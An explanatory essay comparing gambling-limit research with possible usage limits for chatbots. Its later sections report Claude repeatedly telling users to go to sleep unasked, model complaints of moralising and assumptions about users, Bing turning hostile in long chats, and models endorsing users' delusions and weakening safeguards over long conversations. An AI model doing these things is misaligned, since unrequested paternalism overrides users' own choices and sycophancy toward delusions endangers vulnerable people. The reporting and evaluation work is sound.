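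Researchers working with Paf, a gambling operator from the Åland Islands, analysed 4,328 new customers in mainland Finland who mostly played online slot machines. Paf's software had randomly assigned each customer to one of four groups. Three groups saw a single prompt asking how much they were prepared to spend in a week, either while registering, just before their first deposit or just after it. These customers could enter any amount or decline. The fourth group saw no prompt but could find the limits on a profile page. Lowering a limit took effect immediately, while raising or removing one took seven days.

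| Group | Set a limit | Limit-setters who reached it | Limit-setters who raised or removed it | Median loss of those who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.5% | 74% | 41% | 193 |
| Prompt at registration | 45.0% | 47% | 31% | 196 |
| Prompt before first deposit | 38.8% | 53% | 29% | 180 |
| Prompt after first deposit | 21.9% | 61% | 39% | 180 |

(Paf wanted to keep the real sums secret, so the last column uses a scale on which the median loss of all the customers is 100. Losses cover the first 90 days.)

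The prompts made people far more likely to set a limit but had no detectable effect on their losses. Ivanova and colleagues found the same among the 10% of customers who gambled on the most days.

Several things likely explain this. Most customers had little to cut, since the median customer gambled on only three days and about a quarter never came back after the first day. People could also choose a limit too high to affect them, and about half of those who set a limit after a prompt never reached it. Those who did reach it could have it raised or removed after seven days, or go to another site.

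But it is easy to read too much into the result. Across the three prompted groups about 35% of people set a limit, which is 29 percentage points more than without a prompt. Suppose that a limit really does reduce the losses of a person who sets one by 20%. The average loss in the prompted groups would then fall by only about

0.29 × 20% ≈ 6%

The trial couldn't have detected this. Among customers who lost money, its margin of error runs from losses about 20% lower with a prompt to about 7% higher. So we know one prompt at the start does little for customers as a whole, but not whether limits help those who set them. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point and suggest a trial that randomly requires some people to have a limit of a certain size.

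### Why we can't just compare people who set limits with people who don't

Even before any limit takes effect, people who set limits differ from people who don't. Researchers call this a selection problem, and the Finnish trial shows that it can be very misleading.

In the group without a prompt, people who found the tool by themselves and kept their limit lost more than people who set none. The difference was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, or nearly three times as much if the logarithms are natural. In the group with a prompt at registration, people who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. Both groups had the same tool, but someone who saw only one group might conclude that limits make people gamble more or that they work very well, depending on which group it was.

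A more plausible explanation is that the prompt changed which people set limits. People who look for a limit in the settings often know that they have a problem, while those who fill in a box on a form may just be careful with money.

Following the same people before and after they set a limit doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to set limits after an unusually bad spell. If someone normally loses £100 a month, loses £400 in March and sets a limit on 1 April, they would probably lose about £100 in April even without the limit. Comparing the two months would make it look as if the limit had saved them £300.

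In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury had four Australian gambling sites send messages about deposit limits to randomly chosen regular customers, nearly all of whom had already declined to set one. Among the 26,560 people analysed, 0.71% of those who got a message set a limit within five days, against 0.08% of those who didn't. Because the choice of recipients was random, we can be confident that the messages caused the difference. The wording made no clear difference, whether it described the tool, praised its benefits or mentioned that other people found it helpful.

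Heirene and Gainsbury then compared people who set limits with a sample of people who didn't. Those who set limits reduced their stakes and losses more over the next 90 days, at least if they had been light or moderate gamblers. This comparison wasn't randomized. A person who accepts a limit at the second invitation has probably decided to cut down, and might have done so without the limit. The comparison adjusts for how much people had gambled before, but it can't adjust for that decision. People who set limits might also have moved their betting to another site, which the researchers couldn't see.

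Studies of self-exclusion are even harder to interpret. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies*, a 2023 review of research with operators' data, notes that people who exclude themselves tend to gamble less. It also repeats a warning that some people exclude themselves soon after registering, without ever having gambled. These people can hardly be counted as successes for self-exclusion, since they had no gambling to reduce.

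This explains much of the disagreement among experts. Heirene and Wohl say there is robust evidence that limit-setting tools prevent harm, but the studies they cite include Heirene and Gainsbury's, in which people chose for themselves whether to set limits. An earlier and far stricter review by Ladouceur and colleagues looked at 29 studies of tools in real gambling settings and found only six rigorous enough to interpret with confidence, according to *Analyzing Consumer Protection for Gamblers Across Different Online Gambling Operators*.

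Anthropic would face the same problem if it compared Claude users who turn on break reminders with those who don't. The first group may well chat more, since chatting a lot is a reason to want a reminder. Instead, it could invite a random half of its users to set one, then compare everyone it invited, including people who ignored the invitation, with everyone it didn't.

### How the screen changes the limit people choose

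A limit has no effect if it is much higher than the person would ever go. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, suspected that gambling sites were steering customers towards such limits. For example, bet365 asked customers to pick an amount from a menu that went up to £100,000. People who see a large number first tend to choose a larger one, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

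The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools Part 1* (2021) summarises a 2020 field trial in which bet365 invited 45,000 customers without limits to set one. The company showed each customer the usual menu, a menu that stopped at £250, or an empty box for typing an amount. Only 1,731 people (4%) set a limit. Their median limit was equivalent to £14.30 a day with the usual menu, £8.30 with the shorter menu and £7.10 with the empty box. In an analysis that reduces the influence of a few very large limits, the team estimates that each new design lowered limits by about 45%.

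Neither the shorter menu nor the empty box clearly reduced deposits. People who set limits deposited 4% less over 30 days with the shorter menu and 18% less with the empty box, but so few people set limits that both differences could be chance. Across everyone invited, the great majority of whom set no limit, average deposits were £399 with the usual menu, £423 with the shorter one and £402 with the empty box. A customer who deposits £5 a day isn't restricted by a daily limit of either £14 or £8.

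The people who most needed limits were also the most likely to remove them. In this trial, customers who removed their limit within the 30 days had lost an average of £248, compared with £79 for those who kept it.

A second trial with bet365 tested ways to strengthen customers' commitment to a limit. Some customers had to think about why they wanted a limit, others about what advice they would give someone else, and both groups later received their answers by text message. Claude's quiet hours similarly remind Ruth of her own plan. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021), the extra questions put people off, and fewer of them set a limit than in the group with the ordinary screen. Deposits did not differ. Only 861 of 23,592 customers set a limit, so the trial is a weak test of the text messages. It is better evidence that a form for setting limits should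 be short.

Suggesting an amount seems to help more. In an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team offered some people a default limit of £50 that they could change. They chose £62 on average, or £57 if changing the default took an extra step. People who had to fill in an empty box chose an average of £80. But the participants were only imagining a gambling account, and it is easy to accept a low limit when there is no money to bet.

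### Messages and pauses during play

The nearest gambling equivalent to ChatGPT's break prompt is a pop-up in the middle of a slot-machine session. In a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Gambling Issues*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied one that appeared after a player had played 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many people stopped at that point as before the site introduced the message, but they were only about 1% of those who saw it.

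Adding feedback to the pop-up message made it slightly more effective. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) used records of 1.6 million sessions to test the plain message against one that also told players how their play compared with other people's and invited them to think about it. The share who stopped rose from 0.67% with the plain message to 1.39% with the fuller one.

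These figures probably understate how effective a message can be, because people who have just played 1,000 games are unusually determined players and the researchers counted only those who stopped straight away. A pop-up costs a provider almost nothing, so it may be worth having even if it stops only one person in a hundred, but it can't be the main protection for people who find it hard to stop.

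Reviewers disagree about how well pop-ups work in general. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, a 2021 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), finds that they reduce the amount people bet, the speed of play and mistaken beliefs about the odds. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence mixed. It describes one experiment in which critical messages were associated with more gambling, and another study in which warnings slowed people who were winning but not people who were losing. Many of the experiments used simulated machines in a laboratory, where players give up little by stopping.

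*The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes a forced break on the website of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company. After about an hour of continuous play, a message told players that they couldn't gamble for the next 90 seconds and counted down the time. Players couldn't dismiss the message the way they could dismiss a pop-up.

A ninety-second break seems to be too short to reduce gambling. Auer and colleagues studied 7,190 people who had reached the same forced break on Norsk Tipping's gambling terminals, and matched them with similar players who had stopped just short of an hour's play. The break made no difference to how long people played or how much they staked in their next session. In the following 24 hours, players who had been through the break spent more than the others. They may have resented the interruption or hurried to make up for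 it. But, as *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* points out, nobody in the comparison group had played for an hour. People who play for longer may well spend more the next day even without a break.

Later experiments are more useful because they compared breaks of different lengths. In one of them, Hopfgartner and colleagues assigned 21,129 of Norsk Tipping's online players to eight groups, whose breaks after an hour of play lasted 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, which reports on experimental breaks among Norwegian players, found that the longer the forced break, the longer people chose to stay away after it ended. The effect was stronger for players who normally hurried back, and players accepted breaks of up to 15 minutes. (The message had a button for logging out, which may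 have helped, as the option to back out did in the experiment with one sec.)

Most of the benefit disappeared once the experiment ended and the 90-second break returned, so people apparently hadn't learned to pause on their own. The longer break worked while it was in place, which is a reason to keep it.

### Norway's cap, and where players go when they reach it

Norsk Tipping also limits losses. When researchers studied its forced breaks, a customer could lose no more than 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month across all its games, and no more than 10,000 kroner a month on its online casino, bingo and scratch cards. There was also a daily limit. Customers can't opt out, and every bet is linked to a named account, so they can't open a second account under a nickname.

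A cap like this limits what a person can lose with that company, but it is less clear how many people it helps. Losing $2,000 a month is enough to ruin someone on a low income, and most customers never lose close to that much. The available studies also don't compare Norwegians who had the cap with similar people who didn't.

Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King reviewed the evidence on voluntary and mandatory limits in 2021. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* summarizes their conclusions. They thought voluntary limits were best used with other tools, such as self-exclusion. They also thought Norway's experience suggested that mandatory limits might be the only effective way to reduce the harms of excessive gambling. Their main reservation was that high-risk gamblers might go to operators with fewer rules or none.

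Surveys of Norwegian players suggest that most don't gamble elsewhere after reaching the cap. Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths asked 2,352 of Norsk Tipping's online customers about the cap soon after it began. Four-fifths had a positive view of it, and very few had played elsewhere after reaching it. However, Heirene and Wohl, drawing on two surveys, report that 16–18% of higher-risk players said they had turned to other companies. These figures for switching may well be too low, because people who had left Norsk Tipping altogether would not have been in a survey of its customers, and some who stayed may not have wanted to tell a state company about foreign gambling sites.

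Even if the true share who leave for unlicensed sites is somewhat higher, the cap still restrains most high-risk players. But those who leave may be the ones in the worst trouble, and those sites are unlikely to offer them any protection.

Sweden's limit was less successful. In 2020 its government imposed a temporary weekly deposit limit on online casino games because it feared that people would gamble more during the coronavirus pandemic. The limit applied separately at each of Sweden's many licensed operators. Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg (2022), in *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*, surveyed 619 online gamblers, more than half of whom were at moderate risk or worse and had reached the limit. Of the 372 who knew the limit had affected them, 39% believed it had reduced their gambling. Many of the limited players then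 gambled with other operators.

The difference between the two countries makes sense because a Norwegian who reached the cap had to find a foreign site, while a Swede only had to open an account with another company. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* describes how other governments have chosen between these designs. Belgium set a limit of €200 a week for each website, so someone with accounts on five sites could deposit €1,000 a week. Germany set a limit of €1,000 a month for online sports betting across all licensed operators, which stops people from getting around the limit by opening accounts with several of them, but doesn't stop people from using unlicensed ones.

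Mandatory nationwide caps remain rare. Heirene and Wohl consider them ideal for reducing harm, but say the industry and some customers resist them as an intrusion on personal freedom. In the meantime, Heirene and Wohl want governments to promote voluntary limits.

### Britain asks everyone to choose

Britain has taken a middle course by requiring customers to consider a limit but letting them decline it. Since 31 October 2025, operators have had to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit and remind customers every six months to review their accounts, according to Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission. Bird & Bird's *Deposit limits redefined* explains that setting a limit must be the default, so customers who don't want one have to opt out before gambling. Links to the limits must also be easy to find on the home page and the deposit page.

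A second set of rules defines the terms. Some operators subtracted withdrawals from deposits when applying limits. If a customer deposits £100, withdraws £80 and deposits another £100, their gross deposits are £200 but their net deposits are £120. A £150 limit would stop them only if it applied to gross deposits. The Gambling Commission's *New deposit limit rules provide clarity for consumers* (2025) announced that the Commission would standardise these definitions from 30 June 2026.

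Operators then asked for more time to change their systems. The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) postponed the new rules to 30 September 2026. From that date, every operator has to offer a gross limit, show it at least as prominently as any other kind, and use the term "deposit limit" only for gross limits.

Judging by the evidence from Finland and Australia, the prompt will probably lead many more people to set limits, but it is doubtful that they will lose less money. The British rules also include a reminder every six months, which the Finnish trial lacked and which might reach people whose gambling has grown since they signed up. The government could have learned much more by introducing the prompt at different times for randomly chosen customers.

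Chatbot providers could benefit from similar rules on definitions. "Quiet hours" means a block at OpenAI and a reminder at Anthropic, so a parent who knows one product could easily misunderstand the other.

### What carries over to chatbots, and what doesn't

Limits on gambling are easier to justify than limits on chatbots. Operators design their games so that customers lose money on average, and someone who loses £100 less is £100 better off, apart from any fun they missed. An hour less with a chatbot might mean an hour more of sleep or an unfinished job application. If researchers measured only minutes of chatting, they could therefore judge a limit successful when it had left users worse off.

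Money is also a sensible unit for a gambling limit. Ruth could work out how much she can afford to lose on slot machines each month. She would find it harder to decide how many minutes to spend chatting, since some of them are far more useful to her than others.

Forced breaks may also work differently for chatbot users. Gamblers who are losing often want to win their money back, and a pause doesn't remove that wish. Chatbot users have no losses to recover, but they may have an unfinished conversation. A person in distress who has to wait 15 minutes for a reply is worse off than a gambler who has to wait 15 minutes for a spin, so a chatbot with forced breaks would need an exception for people in distress.

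Some of the practical lessons carry over to chatbots more easily. A provider shouldn't measure success by how many users switch a limit on, since the prompts in Finland multiplied the number of gamblers who did so without reducing losses. The bet365 trial also suggests that the highest option in a list could influence what people choose. Claude's list of times for a break reminder runs from 15 minutes to a few hours, and an empty box where users enter their own time would avoid that influence.

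Providers could also copy the delay before a customer can loosen a limit. If Ruth could shorten her quiet hours only from the next day, she would make that decision when she was less tempted, as she did when she made the original plan at noon. On an urgent night, she could still get in after the ten-minute wait suggested earlier.

The evidence on migration is the most worrying for chatbots, because users can switch between them easily, which makes the market much more like Sweden's than Norway's. California's coming two-hour limit for minors applies to each provider separately, so it has the same weakness as Belgium's per-website limit. A German-style limit across all providers would need a shared record of who uses which chatbot and for how long. Many people would object to that more than to a record of their bets, because of what they tell chatbots.

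A service like GAMSTOP would raise less of an objection because it would block only people who asked to be blocked. But someone who blocks themselves from every chatbot may be unable to do their job the next morning, whereas a gambler can give up every betting site without losing anything they need. A version that applied only from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. would suit Ruth much better.

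## Can a model tell when a person should stop?

Almost all the limits described so far depend on time, a count or money. None could distinguish the useful twenty minutes Ruth spent on the email from the hours she then spent on old quarrels. The model can use the whole conversation, so it might pick a better moment to suggest stopping. In the spring of 2026, many people received such suggestions without asking for them.

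### Claude's advice to go to sleep

Claude had been telling people to go to bed since at least March. By mid-May, hundreds of users had described this on Reddit, according to *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some messages said only "get some rest", while others were warmer and more personal. Claude also repeated itself, telling one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight".

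Some people found the advice thoughtful, but others found it annoying, especially as Claude often had the time wrong. One user complained that it often came at about 8:30 in the morning, with a suggestion to resume "in the morning".

Nobody appears to have counted how often the advice came at the wrong hour. The Reddit posts can't provide that figure, because people who got the same advice at 1 a.m. and took it had little reason to post.

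Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed a "bit of a character tic" on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* also describes it as a quirk rather than a built-in feature. Neither description explains what causes the habit, and people have suggested several possibilities.

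Two popular theories were that Anthropic had designed the advice to protect users' well-being, or that it wanted to save computing power by getting people to leave. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and Anthropic had just agreed a large deal for more computing power. But Claude can see how long the current conversation is, and a feature of this kind wouldn't need much more information. McAllister's post is better evidence that the advice wasn't deliberate, because companies don't usually promise to fix something they built on purpose. Anthropic also already has plan allowances that stop people, which is a more reliable way to save computing power than advice Claude has to give three times.

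Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may just be repeating its training data, since many books mention that humans need sleep and get it at night. That is probably part of the explanation, but other companies' models were trained on much the same books and haven't become known for this, so the way Anthropic trains or instructs Claude presumably matters too.

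Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, offered two more possibilities. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives the one for Claude Opus 4.7, the main public model when the story broke. It has a long passage on well-being but no instruction to send anyone to bed. This doesn't rule the theory out, because Anthropic adds other instructions that it doesn't publish, as Willison (2026) found in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. In long conversations it may also attach a reminder to the user's own message, to help Claude remember its instructions. If that reminder mentions well-being, it could set off a remark about rest just when a chat has gone on for hours. (This is speculation, but Anthropic could test it easily by comparing long chats with and without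 the reminder.)

Derikiants also suggests that Claude may be more inclined to produce closing phrases, such as "good night", when its context window (the limited amount of text it can take into account at once) is nearly full. If so, the advice should cluster near the end of the window at any hour of the day, which would at least fit the complaints about breakfast time. Again, only Anthropic has the records to check this.

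It isn't clear whether later models have stopped giving sleep advice, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a count of it for any model. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a collection of reactions to the model that followed, includes many complaints about a judgemental tone, hedging and needless disagreement. One user said that the model formed assumptions about people and acted on them. Another, who had asked for comments on a research idea, said it was more concerned about what kind of person they were. These complaints suggest that a model can overstep in ways other than giving sleep advice.

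The reminders that Anthropic launched in July 2026 appear at times the user has set, so they should at least be well timed. Claude doesn't decide when to ask, though the title of a news report from that month, *Claude AI may ask you if you're using it too much* (Lovejoy, 2026), could suggest that it does.

### What a model can know about its user

A model has access to the user's messages, which can be strong evidence of whether they should stop. If Ruth writes "I really should go to bed" at half past eleven and then asks another question, her message is better evidence than the time. The conversation also shows roughly how many messages she has sent and that she finished the email long ago.

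The time is harder for a model to determine. Anthropic says it supplies the current date at the start of every conversation. Willison found a single slot for this near the end of the prompt for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, with a name that suggests it holds the time as well. But a model that is given the time only at the start can't tell how much has passed. Suppose Ruth opens a chat at ten at night, gives up at one and returns to the same chat at half past eight the next morning. If the model is still working from ten o'clock and the conversation is very long, it may well conclude that it is late at night. Nobody has confirmed that this caused the advice at breakfast, but it is an obvious possible cause, and a provider could prevent it by attaching the time to each message.

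Users can also let Claude search their past chats and build a memory from them. That memory might show that Ruth starts work at seven and has been up past midnight four times this week. But memory may also make a model less likely to push back. One user in *Claude Opus 4.8* found that the model pushed back in incognito mode but not with memory on, and guessed this was because it could refer to many old chats in which he had ignored its suggestion and done something better. By the same logic, a model with a record of Ruth ignoring its bedtime advice for a month might stop giving it.

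The model usually can't know whether a user slept in the afternoon, has tomorrow off, or would otherwise be lying awake. A nurse who chats at 4 a.m. after a late shift may be keeping sensible hours. The model also can't see the user's other apps, or whether someone in the next room is available to talk instead. Even a two-hour gap between messages is ambiguous, because the user might have been asleep or arguing with a sister on the phone.

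*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that distress can change a person's sense of time. It can also make them quicker to accept new information as fact and act on it as advice, particularly if it seems to come from an authority. A chatbot therefore has good reason to mention how late it is, but it should be careful how it does so, because someone in despair may give "you should stop now" far more weight than the model's evidence justifies.

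Pendse and colleagues want chatbots that offer mental health support to be clear about what they can do and what will trigger their limits. They propose, among other things, advance directives, in which people say beforehand how they want to be treated when they are in a bad state. Ruth could do something similar with the personal preferences in Claude's settings. At noon she could ask Claude to remind her about work if she is still talking about her family after eleven. Claude would then need only the time and the topic to follow her request, without having to decide what is good for her.

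Ruth may be able to have the model end the chat. Fable 5.1 told Willison that it can permanently close a conversation if the user asks and confirms, though models' accounts of their own instructions aren't always reliable. Ruth could open a new chat straight away, but she would have to explain the quarrel from the beginning.

### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic trains Claude with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the character Claude should have. According to the document, it is the final authority on that character, though Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it.

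Under the version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not encourage excessive use or reliance when this isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is fine if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it regards moralising as disrespectful.

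These principles start to conflict at about eleven at night. Looking back at noon, Ruth approves of the help with the email but disapproves of the two hours after it. At midnight she wants to carry on, and the decision is hers. The constitution doesn't specify an hour or a number of messages at which one consideration outweighs the other. Mentioning once that it's past midnight and that she said she had an early start seems compatible with both. Telling her to go to bed for the third time doesn't, although whether that would be paternalistic is a question for later.

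The system prompt for Opus 4.7 was more specific, telling Claude not to ask people to stay or try to draw out another message when they indicate that they are ready to finish. Claude has no equally clear rule about when to suggest that someone leave.

Anthropic also changes these instructions often. In September 2026 it removed rules from the Fable 5.1 prompt against thanking people for reaching out, inviting them to keep talking and repeating that Claude is willing to talk, according to a summary that Willison had another company's model write. Claude may still avoid doing these things, because Anthropic may have trained the model well enough not to need the rules.

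OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties, under which its models should support people's connections to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The Model Spec also bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. If a model thinks a user's plan conflicts with the user's goals, it should say so and then respect the user's choice, which is roughly what Anthropic asks of its models too.

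*ai craziness mitigation efforts* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, alongside suicide and self-harm. Such a test can show whether a model responds well to someone who calls it their only friend, but not whether the model can identify the people who need to be told to stop.

### Why most warnings would go to the wrong people

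Suppose a provider builds a detector for users with a problem. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment gives a starting point, so among 100,000 users 150 are affected. Assume that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (Both rates are assumptions, and fairly generous ones for something as vague as emotional attachment.)

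Rightly flagged: 0.90 × 150 = 135

Wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 99,850 ≈ 4,990

Share of flags that are right: 135 ÷ (135 + 4,990) ≈ 2.6%

The detector correctly flags nine in ten affected people, but about 97% of the people it flags are unaffected. The unaffected group is so large that even a small error rate produces thousands of false flags. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 unaffected people.

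This may be tolerable if the only consequence is a gentle message, since nearly 5,000 people would lose a few seconds each and 135 would get a suggestion that might help. But in the slot-machine trials, only about one player in a hundred stopped straight away after a pop-up. At that rate, the message would stop one or two of the 135. If the provider ran the detector every week and its mistakes fell at random, about 93% of unaffected users would get at least one mistaken warning within a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the nurse who chats at 4 a.m., and she would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

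A lockout is much harder to defend. It would shut out 37 unaffected people for every affected one. At a service with 800 million weekly users, it would wrongly lock out about 40 million people each week, some of them during work and a few during a crisis. It might also hurt some of the people it correctly identified, just as Character.AI's ban upset teenagers who depended on its characters.

The results improve a great deal if the provider checks only some users. The table shows results for the same detector in two smaller groups, using made-up figures for how common the problem is in each.

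| Who the detector checks | Affected | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary users | 150 | 135 | 4,990 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 people who chat past midnight most nights, if 10% are affected | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1,000 people who have asked for help to cut down, if half are affected | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

In the last group, the detector adds little because asking people already provides most of the information. A provider could learn more about who needs a limit from one question in the settings than from a model that reads everyone's chats.

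The example also covers only a rare problem. Ruth probably isn't among the 0.15%, since she isn't attached to the chatbot. She has stayed up later than she meant to, and far more than one user in 700 must do that on a given night. So if the model had access to the time, advice about the late hour would be right much more often than a warning about dependence.

More data would make a detector more accurate but would reduce users' privacy. The provider could add a second check, perhaps sleep records from a watch, and flag only people who fail both. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the provider would flag about 122 people rightly and 250 wrongly, so two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong. To do this, it would need sleep records from the roughly 5,125 people whom the first check flagged, of whom about 4,990 don't have the problem.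 It would also hold a list of people it suspects of emotional dependence, most of them wrongly, which an insurer or a divorce lawyer might want to see.

Some of this data can stay on the phone. Many phones already store the owner's bedtime, so the phone could send the chatbot only a signal that bedtime has passed. This would help Ruth and reveal very little, but it wouldn't help anyone find the 150.

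### Long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards

A model may get worse as a chat goes on, which is a reason to cap conversations that doesn't depend on judging the user. A model writes each reply by continuing from the text so far. As that text grows, the developer's instructions make up less of it and the model's own earlier replies make up more. If the model went along with a strange idea in its tenth reply, that reply is part of the text it continues from when it writes the eleventh.

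In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to some people in long chats and declared its love to a journalist. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited people to 50 turns a day and five per conversation, with a question and its answer counting as one turn. It raised the conversation limit to six turns within days and to 30 by June. These were hard limits on adults, but Microsoft introduced them to control the chatbot's behavior, not to keep people from overusing it.

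In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Two months later the company estimated that its newest model stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations chosen for their difficulty.

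Anthropic's figures also show rapid improvement from a poor start. Its *protecting well being of users* (2025) reports that in simulated multi-message conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 56% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 78% and Opus 4.5 86%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could correct course when given real conversations that had already gone wrong with an older model. Opus 4.5 did so 70% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. Both rates are lower than in the simulated conversations, evidently because bad earlier replies make it harder to give a good next one.

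Progress seems to have levelled off since then, at least by Anthropic's own measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was about as safe as Opus 4.8 over several turns, and in September the company reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5.

Two independent tests from 2026 suggest that the answer depends heavily on the model. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues created 30 fictional users based on 40 real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Another AI model played the users. In each 16-turn conversation, the user moved from casual chat to talk of self-harm or harming others. Each conversation had two matching versions, one in which the user held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was conscious, and one in which they didn't.

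When the user was deluded, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their turns. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that anyone can download, and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. Delusion barely changed how often models recognised distress, but it made them up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve this. It helped only to have the model check for delusions and then plan its response, and the weaker models were unreliable at the check.

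The weaker models noticed that something was wrong and carried on anyway, which is relevant to whether a model can tell when someone should stop. The test is less informative about length, because the users became more distressed as the conversations went on, so we can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distress. Sixteen turns is also short compared with Ruth's three hours. A better test would put the same alarming message at the third turn of some conversations and the two-hundredth turn of others.

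The other test, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), examined chatbots through the chat interface that ordinary people use. It reports that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but that even updated models showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour. Results also differed greatly between the chat interface and the direct connection that programmers use. This calls for caution about *Lost in Delusion*, since Aquilina and colleagues gave their models only a minimal system prompt and switched off their reasoning.

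*LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A fixed cap is poorly suited to this variation. If one chat goes wrong at the eighth turn and another is still fine at the eightieth, a 30-turn limit comes too late for the first and interrupts the second needlessly.

A cap for this purpose would also work differently from one meant to get Ruth to bed, because it has to clear the conversation but doesn't have to keep the person away. Microsoft let people start a new chat immediately until they reached the daily limit, and the new chat was free of whatever had gone wrong in the old one. California's one-hour session limit for minors won't clear the conversation if a teenager can take a short break and reopen the same chat. Starting a new chat won't help much either if the chatbot's memory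 carries over the old ideas.

Providers have gentler options than a cap. Anthropic uses reminders in long conversations, and it found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on its website. A second model that hasn't taken part in the conversation could also read it from time to time. If measures like these work as well after 200 messages as after 20, the argument for capping conversations with the best chatbots becomes quite weak, though it remains much stronger for a companion app built on a small open model.

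## Do providers gain or lose when people use chatbots less?

Providers decide whether to build most of these limits, and a limit that works can save or lose them money. If Ruth pays a flat monthly fee, her provider saves a little whenever she goes to bed at eleven. If she pays by use, it loses some. Either way, it loses money if she stops coming back, which probably matters more than when she goes to bed.

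### What one more hour is worth

A provider's gain from one more hour of use is roughly:

advertising income + metered fees + effect on renewals − computing cost

Metered fees are charges that rise with use. The effect on renewals is the change in the chance that a customer stays, multiplied by what the provider would earn from that customer later. On a free service, staying means coming back. Computing costs matter more for a chatbot than for most websites because the model generates each reply from scratch.

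The figures below are invented, in US cents per extra hour of chatting.

| Service and user | Advertising | Metered fees | Renewals | Computing | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free service with adverts | 15 | 0 | 2 | −10 | +7 |
| Flat subscription, hesitant new customer | 0 | 0 | 120 | −10 | +110 |
| Flat subscription, settled heavy user | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Pay-per-use | 0 | 30 | 2 | −10 | +22 |

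The new customer's 120 cents is based on the assumptions that a renewal brings in $60 of later profit and that an extra hour of use makes the customer two percentage points more likely to renew (0.02 × $60 = $1.20). The settled user would renew anyway, so another hour only adds to the computing bill.

Suppose the subscription costs $20 a month. At three hours a night, Ruth chats for 90 hours a month, which costs her provider $9 and leaves it $11. Someone who chats for 250 hours costs $25, so the provider loses $5 on them. But the provider wanted that person to form a habit in the first month, when each hour was worth over a dollar to it. It can't easily build a product that people use every day but never for eight hours.

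A limit that cut Ruth's nightly three hours to one would save the provider 60 hours of use, or $6, a month. If the limit annoyed her and raised her chance of canceling by more than ten percentage points, the provider would lose more than it saved. If she had been about to cancel because she was sick of being tired, the same limit would keep her as a customer. So a provider that charges a flat fee can profit from a limit that its users welcome.

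### Why plan allowances are not wellbeing measures

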